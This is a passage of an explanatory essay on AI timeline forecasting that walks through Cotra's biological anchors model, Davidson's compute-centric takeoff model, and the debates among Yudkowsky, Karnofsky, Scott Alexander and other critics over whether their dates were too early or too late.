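Cotra chose the weights partly by working down from the anchor requiring the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or lower. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might put it nearer one in three. The evolution anchor got a weight of 10%, the difference between her two estimates.

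Cotra assigned 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to short horizons, 30% to medium horizons, 15% to long horizons and 10% to the genome anchor. She reserved another 10% for the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. In that case, she assumed no transformative AI this century, which she called somewhat conservative.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Floor for the median |
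|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |
| None of these | 10% | Above evolution | – | – |

Some of these numbers differ in other accounts. Epoch AI gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, the reverse of Cotra's July 2020 text. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised the draft that year, warned that the numbers were still changing.

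For the anchors that require less computation, the requirement falls more slowly and has less room to fall. Cotra reasoned that if transformative AI already needs little computation, researchers have fewer ways left to reduce it.

### From 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to the year 2045

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra had to forecast spending on training runs. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. For later years, she considered how much a company could raise if it thought it might train a transformative model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and were worth nearly $1 trillion each. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for such a project. Cotra concluded that a project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, including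 about $100 billion for the final training run.

That implies that spending doubles roughly every two years from 2025. She capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost a total of about 1.7% of one year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

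For chips, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this number would double every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10²⁴. The table applies these assumptions to the medium-horizon anchor. It simplifies her model by having spending grow at a constant rate until it reaches the cap, rather than slow down gradually. The cap is about $440 billion in 2045, assuming US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020.

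| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $4.6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $22 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

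In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times what anyone can afford. The gap narrows to about twelvefold by 2040 and closes in 2045. By the same calculation, the median requirement becomes affordable in the late 2020s for the lifetime anchor, the late 2030s for the short-horizon anchor, the mid-2040s for the genome anchor, the early 2060s for the long-horizon anchor and the late 2070s for the evolution anchor.

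Anchors with 65% of the weight therefore have median compute requirements that become affordable by about 2045. The overall median is later because each anchor covers a wide range of requirements. Half of the medium anchor's probability, for example, lies above 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The remaining 35% is on long horizons, evolution and the case where every anchor is too low.

### 2050, 2052 and 2053

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the full model gives a median of 2052, with about an 8% chance that the computation is affordable by 2030 and a 46% or 47% chance by 2050. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave her own median as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Some discussions of the report use 2053, probably from a slightly different reading of the same curve. The choice among these three dates does not affect the argument.

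The model estimates when the computation needed for transformative AI becomes affordable, which may not be when such AI arrives. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early arrival, since a developer might have the money but lack suitable data or run into regulation. She thought it understated the chance over longer periods, because by then researchers might have found cheaper routes than training one enormous model. Her own distribution was therefore somewhat wider than the model's.

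### Which way the judgement calls leaned

Algorithmic progress is the most obvious place to look for a bias toward earlier or later dates. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on it, less than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra used longer halving times, of 2 to 3.5 years. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition, but not at a transformative model that nobody had built. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much slower progress should be. She admitted there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the rate the other way.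 Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* a later finding that she had underestimated the combined growth of computation and algorithmic efficiency.

In the worked example, however, the floor matters more than the halving time. If the medium-horizon requirement halves every 16 months but still stops at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the date stays at 2045, because the requirement reaches the floor long before anyone can afford that much compute. Removing the floor but keeping the two-year halving time gives 2043, and making both changes gives 2040. Hadshar found something similar in the full model, where lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to about 2.7 years barely changed the results. Critics who think Cotra assumed too slow a rate of progress therefore also need to explain why she was wrong about how far progress could go.

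The tenfold increase over the brain's computing power makes a bigger difference. Without it, the medium anchor's requirement would be about a hundred times lower, and the date in the worked example would be 2038. Cotra's comparisons with cameras and eyes support some increase, but they can hardly show that it should be tenfold rather than twofold or fiftyfold.

Cotra's forecast of chip prices, by contrast, favoured an earlier date. FLOP per dollar had recently been doubling about every 3.5 years, more slowly than in the past. She chose 2.5 years, partly because a technical adviser told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement. A doubling time of 3.5 years would move the worked example from 2045 to 2051. She considered her price forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's technical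 forecasts. Her spending forecast also favoured an early date, since it required the cost of the largest training run to double about every six months until 2025.

More of the open choices delay the date than bring it forward. Besides making the brain adjustment and assuming limits on algorithmic progress, Cotra left the evolution anchor higher than she thought likely and ruled out transformative AI this century if every anchor was too low. She called some of these choices "conservative", meaning that they led to later dates. This lends some support to the charge that the forecast was too late. But her choices on chips and spending offset much of the delay, and someone trying to produce a safely distant date would have had little reason to make them. The mixture looks more like the work of a forecaster who was cautious about unfamiliar claims and fairly bold about extending trends in spending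 and hardware.

The weights given to the six anchors affect the early years of the forecast more than the median. Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and that when she tried weighting all six anchors equally, the median hardly moved but the chances of transformative AI within five or ten years were quite different. Equal weights would more than triple the share of the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute of the six. The early years mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which Cotra said mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. She referred to Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

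Cotra described this question as both "decision relevant and persuasion relevant". The answer would affect the budget, and a good case for early arrival would help convince people Open Philanthropy wanted to work on the problem. She said that if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, the organisation would have changed its priorities considerably, perhaps moving towards work with high school students and broad education.

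Open Philanthropy had a clear stake in early dates. A larger weight on the lifetime anchor would have strengthened the case for its existing programme, so Cotra's low weight is harder to explain as bias towards urgency. She rejected a larger weight because AI systems at the time learned much less efficiently than children and because the market argument counted against very cheap transformative AI.

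### The draft and its reviewers

Cotra released the report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many inputs were not well pinned down and that she had not fully incorporated the feedback received since July. She asked readers not to share its main graphs on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

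Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, nevertheless relied on the report. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, though he considered its many assumptions a weakness. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that its method influenced his timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's judgement. Open Philanthropy may have had no official forecast, but the disclaimer carries less weight because its leader favoured this one.

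The project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though Cotra said the report should not be taken to represent either one's views. One forum commenter later recalled footnotes saying that advisers Cotra respected had shorter timelines because of their views on horizon length. In the main text, Cotra describes a similar disagreement with several researchers, who had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training. If so, horizons would be short, and transformative AI would be affordable years earlier. She gave that as a reason for putting 20% on the short-horizon anchor, so the argument for shorter timelines affected the result but did not determine it.

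Roodman, whose model of economic growth had given a date of 2047, reviewed a version of the report in April 2020, five months before its release. His main objection was that Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, although they contradict one another. Roodman saw them all as uncertain measurements of the same quantity, the computation that transformative AI requires. The standard way to combine such measurements is to multiply the probabilities they give each value and rescale the result, which favours values that every measurement allows.

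Averaging the anchors' probability distributions can give a very different answer from multiplying them. Suppose one anchor centres on 10³¹ FLOP and another on 10³⁸, with equal uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Averaging leaves probability clustered around both values, while multiplying produces a single peak near 3 × 10³⁴, even if that value was unlikely under both anchors.

Commenters who discussed the review when it became public replied that the anchors are competing hypotheses. Short and long horizons can't both describe the first transformative model, so a compromise between them may not describe any model. The commenters seem right about the arithmetic, and Cotra's July draft kept the averaging. But Roodman also wanted her to explain why the anchors disagreed, in the hope of settling on one. He suggested a single model with two levels. At the lower level, a network learns as an animal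 does during its life. At the higher, AI researchers search for better designs, as evolution did. This model would have replaced some of the weighting, the part of the report Cotra found hardest to justify, with an argument about how learning and design search fit together.

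## How the 2023 takeoff model moved the date to the early 2040s

Cotra's model extended past trends in chips and algorithms and made no allowance for AI systems helping to improve either. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added that help and got a median of 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's model. His date is for the point when AI could do all the cognitive work in the world economy (his definition of AGI), which is a more demanding event than the one Cotra forecast.

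Davidson's main subject was the length of takeoff, the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely and everything the brain does in a physical job, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a boiler. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so automating 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. AI "could automate" a task if businesses could profitably adapt within a year and there are enough chips to replace the workers, whether or not businesses have adapted yet.

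### The distance between 20% and 100%

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. For the largest training run in any year,

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

Davidson assumed that AI can do more tasks as the effective FLOP used to train it rises. In his best-guess scenario, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ produces AI that can do all of them. The ratio between the two amounts, here 10,000, is the "effective FLOP gap".

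Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for the size of this gap was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, which suggests a gap of about a factor of 100,000. Studies of brain size and IQ suggested a factor nearer 100. The gap would be larger than 100,000 if AI could learn the first tasks from short training episodes but needed feedback over months to learn the last ones. Davidson settled on 10,000 but thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

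If full automation always requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a wider gap makes it arrive sooner but makes takeoff longer. AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks at an earlier date, and its help with research then speeds up progress to full automation. Takeoff lasts longer because its start date moves earlier by more than its end date does.

### How partial automation speeds up the rest

The loop begins when a larger training run lets AI take over more tasks. Suppose it takes over half of them. The workers who did those tasks move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many people and twice the output. If AI also at least doubles the output of the tasks it took over, total output at least doubles.

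Output can rise further because there can be far more AI systems than there were workers, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Davidson used a standard economic formula, the CES production function, in which plenty of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another. With his best-guess setting, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by

at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³.

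For x = 0.5, the range is 2 to 8. For x = 0.2, it is only 1.25 to about 2, even with an unlimited number of AI systems. The full model is further limited because some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI without additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

A larger economy can spend more on chips, which makes the next training run larger. Davidson also assumed that investment would rise once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments would "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's chips devoted to the largest training run would then roughly triple each year until it reached a cap, and spending on chip and software research would grow faster.

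AI also does a growing share of the research. Automating half of research tasks at least doubles annual progress in the short run, by the same arithmetic as for output. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute, which allows AI to take over more tasks and speeds up research further. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's longer document, estimates that in a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, AI matters more to research growth than rising human effort once it has automated about 25% of tasks.

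A small example shows how faster research shortens the wait. Suppose the largest training run is still a factor of 100, or two powers of ten, short of full automation. Effective compute grows by 0.4 powers of ten a year, with 0.1 coming from bigger budgets and 0.3 from research. That is close to the rate Davidson expected from human effort alone once the share of chips had reached its cap. The remaining time is

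2 / 0.4 = 5 years.

If AI doubles the speed of research, growth rises to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 powers of ten a year, and the remaining time falls to

2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.9 years.

Budgets are growing no faster than before, so the time falls by less than half. If research speed doubles again when half the distance is left, the second half takes about 0.8 years instead of 1.4, and the total drops to 2.2 years. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, crossing the whole gap took about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 with AI's help.

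### A median of 2043 and a takeoff of three years

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. He adapted Cotra's distribution for the computation needed for full automation. Because full automation is harder than transformative AI, he made the requirement ten times higher, which delays the date. He also lowered the chance that even evolution's computation would be too little from 10% to 4%, which brings the date forward.

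He also repeated the exercise with a much lower requirement, centred on about 10³¹ FLOP. This is the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which covers models that get feedback within seconds or minutes.

| Probability | Full automation by, main run | Takeoff shorter than, main run | Full automation by, low requirement | Takeoff shorter than, low requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 years | 2027 | 0.5 years |
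| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 years | 2033 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 years | 2044 | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054 | 6.1 years |

Each column is a separate distribution, so a row doesn't describe a single scenario. The takeoff figures also leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100.

The median takeoff is shorter than the best-guess 5 years partly because the typical gap in these simulations was about 2,000 instead of 10,000. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared the result to skiing down Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still fast and terrifying.

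Davidson kept the three-year median in his own estimate but widened the range, giving a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He did this because sudden jumps in AI ability could shorten the takeoff and practical delays could lengthen it. He also expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

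These dates are less exact than they look. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page on a development copy of the project's website, gives a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.

Several changes contributed to the ten-year shift from Cotra's model. With the requirement fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson's best-guess date was 2044, and the comparable date from Cotra's model was 2050. AI's help with research and economic growth made the date about six years earlier, and faster growth in training budgets made it about two years earlier, while other additions made it somewhat later. Davidson's best guess moved about another five years earlier when he included the option of running a model for longer on each problem, which can make up for a smaller training run.

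When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the effort wasted when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Lowering the training requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP also moved the median date ten years earlier, as much as the whole change from Cotra's model to Davidson's. Anyone who already thought that training needed only short horizons could therefore get a date in the early 2030s from Open Philanthropy's own model.

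Some of Davidson's choices still favoured later dates. Most measurements he knew of showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for AGI and called this "conservative". He wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Other choices favoured earlier dates, since the model leaves out delays in putting AI to work and any shortage of training data. As with Cotra's report, the choices don't seem to lean consistently in either direction.

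### Objections from both sides

Critics disagreed about whether Davidson's dates were too early or too late. Trent Kannegieter gave five arguments for a later median and posted them publicly with Davidson's encouragement. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of the draft saw a good chance that takeoff would come much sooner and go much faster than the model implied. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still considered it close to the best this kind of analysis could do.

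One worry was that obstacles outside the laboratory would slow the loop down. Davidson had partly allowed for the time businesses need to reorganise by assuming a narrower gap, but the reviewer doubted that this was a good substitute. Growth can run away only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks almost to nothing, and the reviewer wanted Davidson either to defend that assumption or to model the delay directly.

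Davidson listed the missing delays as a limitation, but he expected them to be small in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and no wary customers. This reply is reasonable for the research part of the loop but weaker for the wider economy. His own estimates generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for such frictions.

Diminishing returns to research could also weaken the loop. The model represents them with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and take a year to double that total. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is greater than 1, the same chips can now run more than twice as many AI systems, so the next doubling takes less than a year. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

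Davidson calculated an r of about 2.5 from progress in image recognition, then halved it to 1.25, following Cotra's argument that progress towards AGI would be slower. His simulations used values from 0.8 to 5, and r fell towards zero as software approached its physical limits. The model therefore accounts for diminishing returns, but his best guess is only slightly above the threshold at which software progress can keep accelerating by itself. He also acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold software back, and the full model includes that limit.

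The reviewer considered the evidence for the effective FLOP gap one of the model's three most serious weaknesses. Many of Davidson's comparisons measured how much computation it takes to go from weak to strong performance at a single activity, such as Go. But AI can surpass every human at one task while remaining useless at another, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the distance between the easiest tasks and the hardest. The reviewer also objected that Davidson had averaged several figures that were lower bounds. If one lower bound is 100 and another is 10,000, the gap is at least 10,000. This objection is persuasive and suggests a slower takeoff. In Davidson's model, however, a wider gap also means an earlier date for full automation.

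Two of the reviewer's other points suggested earlier dates. The first was that better algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. The switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, seemed to have this effect. The reviewer calculated that a single improvement of this kind could be worth about 150 times more at the scale of AGI than at the scale of 2022. The second was that some new technique, such as getting a model to reason in steps, might quickly close the remaining gap to AGI.

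Davidson found the arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing but put the chance of a large jump near human level at about 6%. He also raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly because of such jumps.

The reviewer also asked whether the model would have predicted the next ten years of AI progress if it had been started in 2012. Such a test would have been useful even though Davidson had fitted some of the model's inputs to that period.

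Later work has changed some of the inputs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, expresses the gap as a share of the distance, in powers of ten, between existing training runs and full automation. It sets that share at 0.52. Davidson's best guess is equivalent to about 0.35, because his gap covered 4 of the roughly 11.5 powers of ten between the largest training run of 2022 and full automation.

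The rate of algorithmic progress has made a bigger difference to the date. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer figures, including much faster algorithmic progress, and got AGI in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues more generally that the inputs Davidson added, especially how quickly and how far AI can automate research, are as uncertain as Cotra's and dominate the result.

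### A spreadsheet from December 2021

Davidson's report came out about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT made short timelines much more respectable, so the timing fits the suspicion that Open Philanthropy published earlier dates only once they were fashionable. In the December 2025 forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked whether the organisation had put substantial money or its reputation behind shorter timelines before ChatGPT.

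An engineer who had worked extensively on the project replied that the basic model and argument had existed since at least December 2021, in a spreadsheet Davidson built. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results. According to the engineer, the report was essentially final well before ChatGPT appeared.

The documents mostly support this account. The *Takeoff speeds report* links to an old spreadsheet version of the model and gives the size of the largest public training run "as of July 2022". It also cites a paper from October 2022, so Davidson was still editing at least that late, which leaves little time for "well before". The project also involved people outside the funder. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and Davidson thanked both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky for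 feedback.

Another commenter in the thread argued that a large, dysfunctional organisation could not have reacted to ChatGPT within two months. Its leaders would have had to notice the shift in opinion, change their strategy, tell their staff and prepare a long technical report for release. The commenter added that such reports usually took more than a year, including a slow final stage of expert review.

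This is good evidence that Davidson did not develop the argument in response to ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about the decision to publish. Even if the report was ready well before the end of November, someone still chose to release it in early 2023, and neither commenter explained the wait. Both were recalling events from three or four years earlier, and the engineer had helped build the model. The engineer also didn't say what date the 2021 spreadsheet gave, so it isn't clear that Open Philanthropy had a median in the early 2040s then.

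Davidson's announcement, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, described the report as a draft. So did *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, GovAI's page about a talk he gave in March 2023. The official version on Open Philanthropy's website is dated 27 June 2023, almost seven months after ChatGPT's release.

Cotra publicly moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, so the claim that the organisation's staff published shorter dates only after ChatGPT is false. Critics could still make a narrower complaint, that for at least a year Open Philanthropy had a working model of how AI could speed up its own development while its best-known published forecast left that effect out.

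## Critics who said 2050 was too late, and Cotra's revision

In December 2021, while Davidson was still developing his spreadsheet, Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known attack on Cotra's report. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, running from 1988 to 2020. He argued that no one can use a biological quantity to predict when AGI will arrive. He also thought that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

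### Twenty watts

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. In 1988 he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would come with it. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

Later forecasters picked other quantities. Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006, somebody on the internet added up the computation in every brain that evolution produced, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. Each thought the previous forecaster had measured the wrong thing. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had done the same with the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network.

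He thought the mistake was more basic than the choice of quantity. The arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in such different ways. They presumably use computation in different ways too. He argued that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how either of them uses it.

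Cotra had tried to account for growing knowledge by assuming that the required computation would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the period from 2006 to 2021, where it implies roughly a 50-fold improvement. A researcher with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation should therefore have been able to reproduce anything that deep learning achieved in 2021, which he found absurd. In 2006 researchers could barely train a network with many layers. In 2007 the team leading the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better results by making one model bigger.

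At this point in the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character insists that its model fits the past very well. When asked how, the character doesn't answer, and Yudkowsky notes instead that he can't predict what they would say. Cotra's main source doesn't answer the question either, because it measured progress only from AlexNet in 2012, when the switch to deep learning was already under way, and so missed the gain from the switch. If another switch of that size came before 2050, her halving time would be too long, but both sides were guessing about whether one would come.

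### Useless, or too late?

Yudkowsky had his Open Philanthropy character object that it is odd to call a method worthless and then say which way it errs, and he conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He then restated his position as two claims: the biological estimate provides very little information about arrival dates, and his own view of AI implies that Open Philanthropy's dates "happen to be too long".

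The essay contains much less about that second view. Yudkowsky guessed that if developers reached AGI with methods as wasteful as those of 2021, they would probably do so before about 2040, because somebody would have found better methods by then. He put three question marks after the year. Astral Codex Ten adds that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He published no probability distribution to compare with Cotra's.

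Yudkowsky did argue that the computation needed to build AI should fall over time, because knowledge of how to build it accumulates and people rarely lose it. In 1960 the least computationally demanding way known to produce a mind might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, the method of improving a neural network by many small adjustments that reduce its errors, cut that number by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Further discoveries should bring it closer to the much smaller amount of computation that a single brain uses. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning improved the estimate, but he still considered it a bad kind of estimate to make.

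This is a good reason to expect the requirement to fall, but Cotra expected that too. In her medium-horizon anchor, it fell a thousandfold before reaching its floor. She and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far and how quickly it would fall, and he had no figures of his own. He was also more pessimistic than Cotra about the methods of 2020. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, so he expected early AGI to come from some new method. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work with enough computation.

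Yudkowsky also had a theory about why the median was 2050. In the 1980s the writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI always land about thirty years ahead, as Cotra's 2020 report did. Yudkowsky remarked that he had been wondering which adjustable parameters let the model reach "the psychologically overdetermined final figure" of thirty years. He was accusing the report of bias toward a number that sounds reasonable. Such a bias fits the charge that 2050 was too late, but a funder's influence isn't needed to explain it, since Platt had noticed the same habit decades before Open Philanthropy existed.

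Karnofsky disputed the evidence for Platt's law. He thought that a trend line through past forecasts would have put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. A commenter fitted a trend line and agreed. When he excluded forecasts beyond 2100, however, the line was more favorable to Platt's law, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Because support for the law depends on which forecasts are excluded, it is weak evidence against a particular report.

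### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky's main answer, in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* of December 2021, was that Yudkowsky had confused a bound with a prediction. The report described an amount of computation that would probably be enough to build transformative AI, and readers could accept that without believing that developers would build it by training one enormous network. If somebody found a method that needed less computation, AI would arrive sooner. Karnofsky argued that even the evolution anchor was informative as a bound, because it implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, which should matter to someone who thought that AI might be a thousand years away.

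He admitted that the comparisons with biology were loose and involved a lot of guesswork. But he didn't think that large differences between two processes disproved the guess that one would need no more computation than the other.

Commenters pressed Karnofsky on the huge estimate for evolution. One argued that programmers often reduce the computation a given approach needs by a factor of ten, but that a ten-billion-fold reduction nearly always comes from a different kind of algorithm, whose requirements can't be inferred from those of the old one. The commenter asked what would change in Karnofsky's argument if the estimate were 10⁶⁰ instead of 10⁴³. Another replied that the bound is hard to reject, because doing so means believing that a giant company with 10⁴³ operations and several years to work would still probably fail without the kind of idea that appears once every one to three decades.

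The second commenter seems right that the bound means something, but it doesn't help much with the choice between 2030 and 2050, which is what Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy disagreed about. Karnofsky more or less accepted this, writing that a person who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology had no reason to change their mind. But for him, at least, Cotra's report did more than set a bound. He said it had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some biological arguments for earlier dates were weaker than he had thought.

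Karnofsky's reply also contains the best support for the too-late charge from anyone at Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky, who headed the organisation, wrote that because of the burden of proof, he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to adjust their views "in a conservative direction", which meant toward later dates than the report by itself made most reasonable.

Karnofsky said his motive was caution about a surprising claim. That is different from wanting to look respectable, but the two are hard to separate in practice, since people place the burden of proof on whatever sounds strange to those around them. A commenter pointed out that in deciding what to do, as opposed to what to believe, the burden falls on those who want to wait. Karnofsky agreed. He said he often acted as though there were 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought his work would have most influence in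 that case. That was much sooner than the date his organisation was known for.

### Why so many anchors pointed to the same decades

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, objected that the result depends on one or two weak parameters, however many anchors the model uses. This is possible because, in the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms together shrink the gap between affordable and required computation tenfold about every two and a half years. Even a tenfold error in the training requirement therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years.

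A mistake in the trends affects the forecast more because it applies to the whole gap, which is still more than ten-million-fold in 2025. Leaving aside Cotra's floor on the requirement, her trends close the gap in about 18 years, and trends 50% faster would close it in about 12. The trends were also the inputs she had researched least.

Another critic, quoted in *Ajeya Cotra*, an index of what Astral Codex Ten has published about her, complained that the report "doesn't seem aware of what argument it's making". The complaint has some merit, since most of the report's ingenuity went into reasoning about brains, genomes and nematodes, while its dates depended heavily on how long some ordinary trends would continue.

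Scott Alexander (2022) was troubled that four of Cotra's six anchors, including two he considered exotic, gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though her estimates of the computing requirement spanned seventeen powers of ten. The growth rates explain most of this. If the computing available grows by a power of ten every two and a half years, anchors that differ by six or seven powers of ten will give dates only about 16 years apart. Because the anchors all share the same trends, their agreement neither confirms the date nor indicates that Cotra steered them toward 2050.

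Alexander then changed the inputs to suit his own views:

- He raised the weight on the lifetime anchor, dropped the genome anchor and put equal weight on the rest.
- He cut the most that a developer would spend from 1% of national output to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2% a year.
- He had the computation requirement halve every 1.5 years, faster than Cotra assumed.
- He had the price of computation halve every 3.5 years, more slowly than she assumed.

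His changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, which he thought was a small shift for so many adjustments. That counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's argument, but the changes partly cancelled out. Faster algorithms and more weight on the lifetime anchor make the date earlier, while smaller budgets and more expensive chips make it later. His test therefore can't show how far the median would move if Cotra's errors all pushed it in the same direction.

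Alexander narrowly sided with Cotra against Yudkowsky. He accepted that natural and artificial devices usually have efficiencies within a few powers of ten of each other, and that more computation drives AI progress fairly reliably. He therefore thought the report deserved an update that was not "literally zero". A defender in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* later called the report's approach the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others, but conceded that the evidence for the assumption about natural and artificial devices was an eight-page document with few examples. Yudkowsky's objection directly targets that assumption, so neither defence really answers him. They do show that a reader can grant much of what he said and still find the report somewhat informative.

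### Twelve more powers of ten

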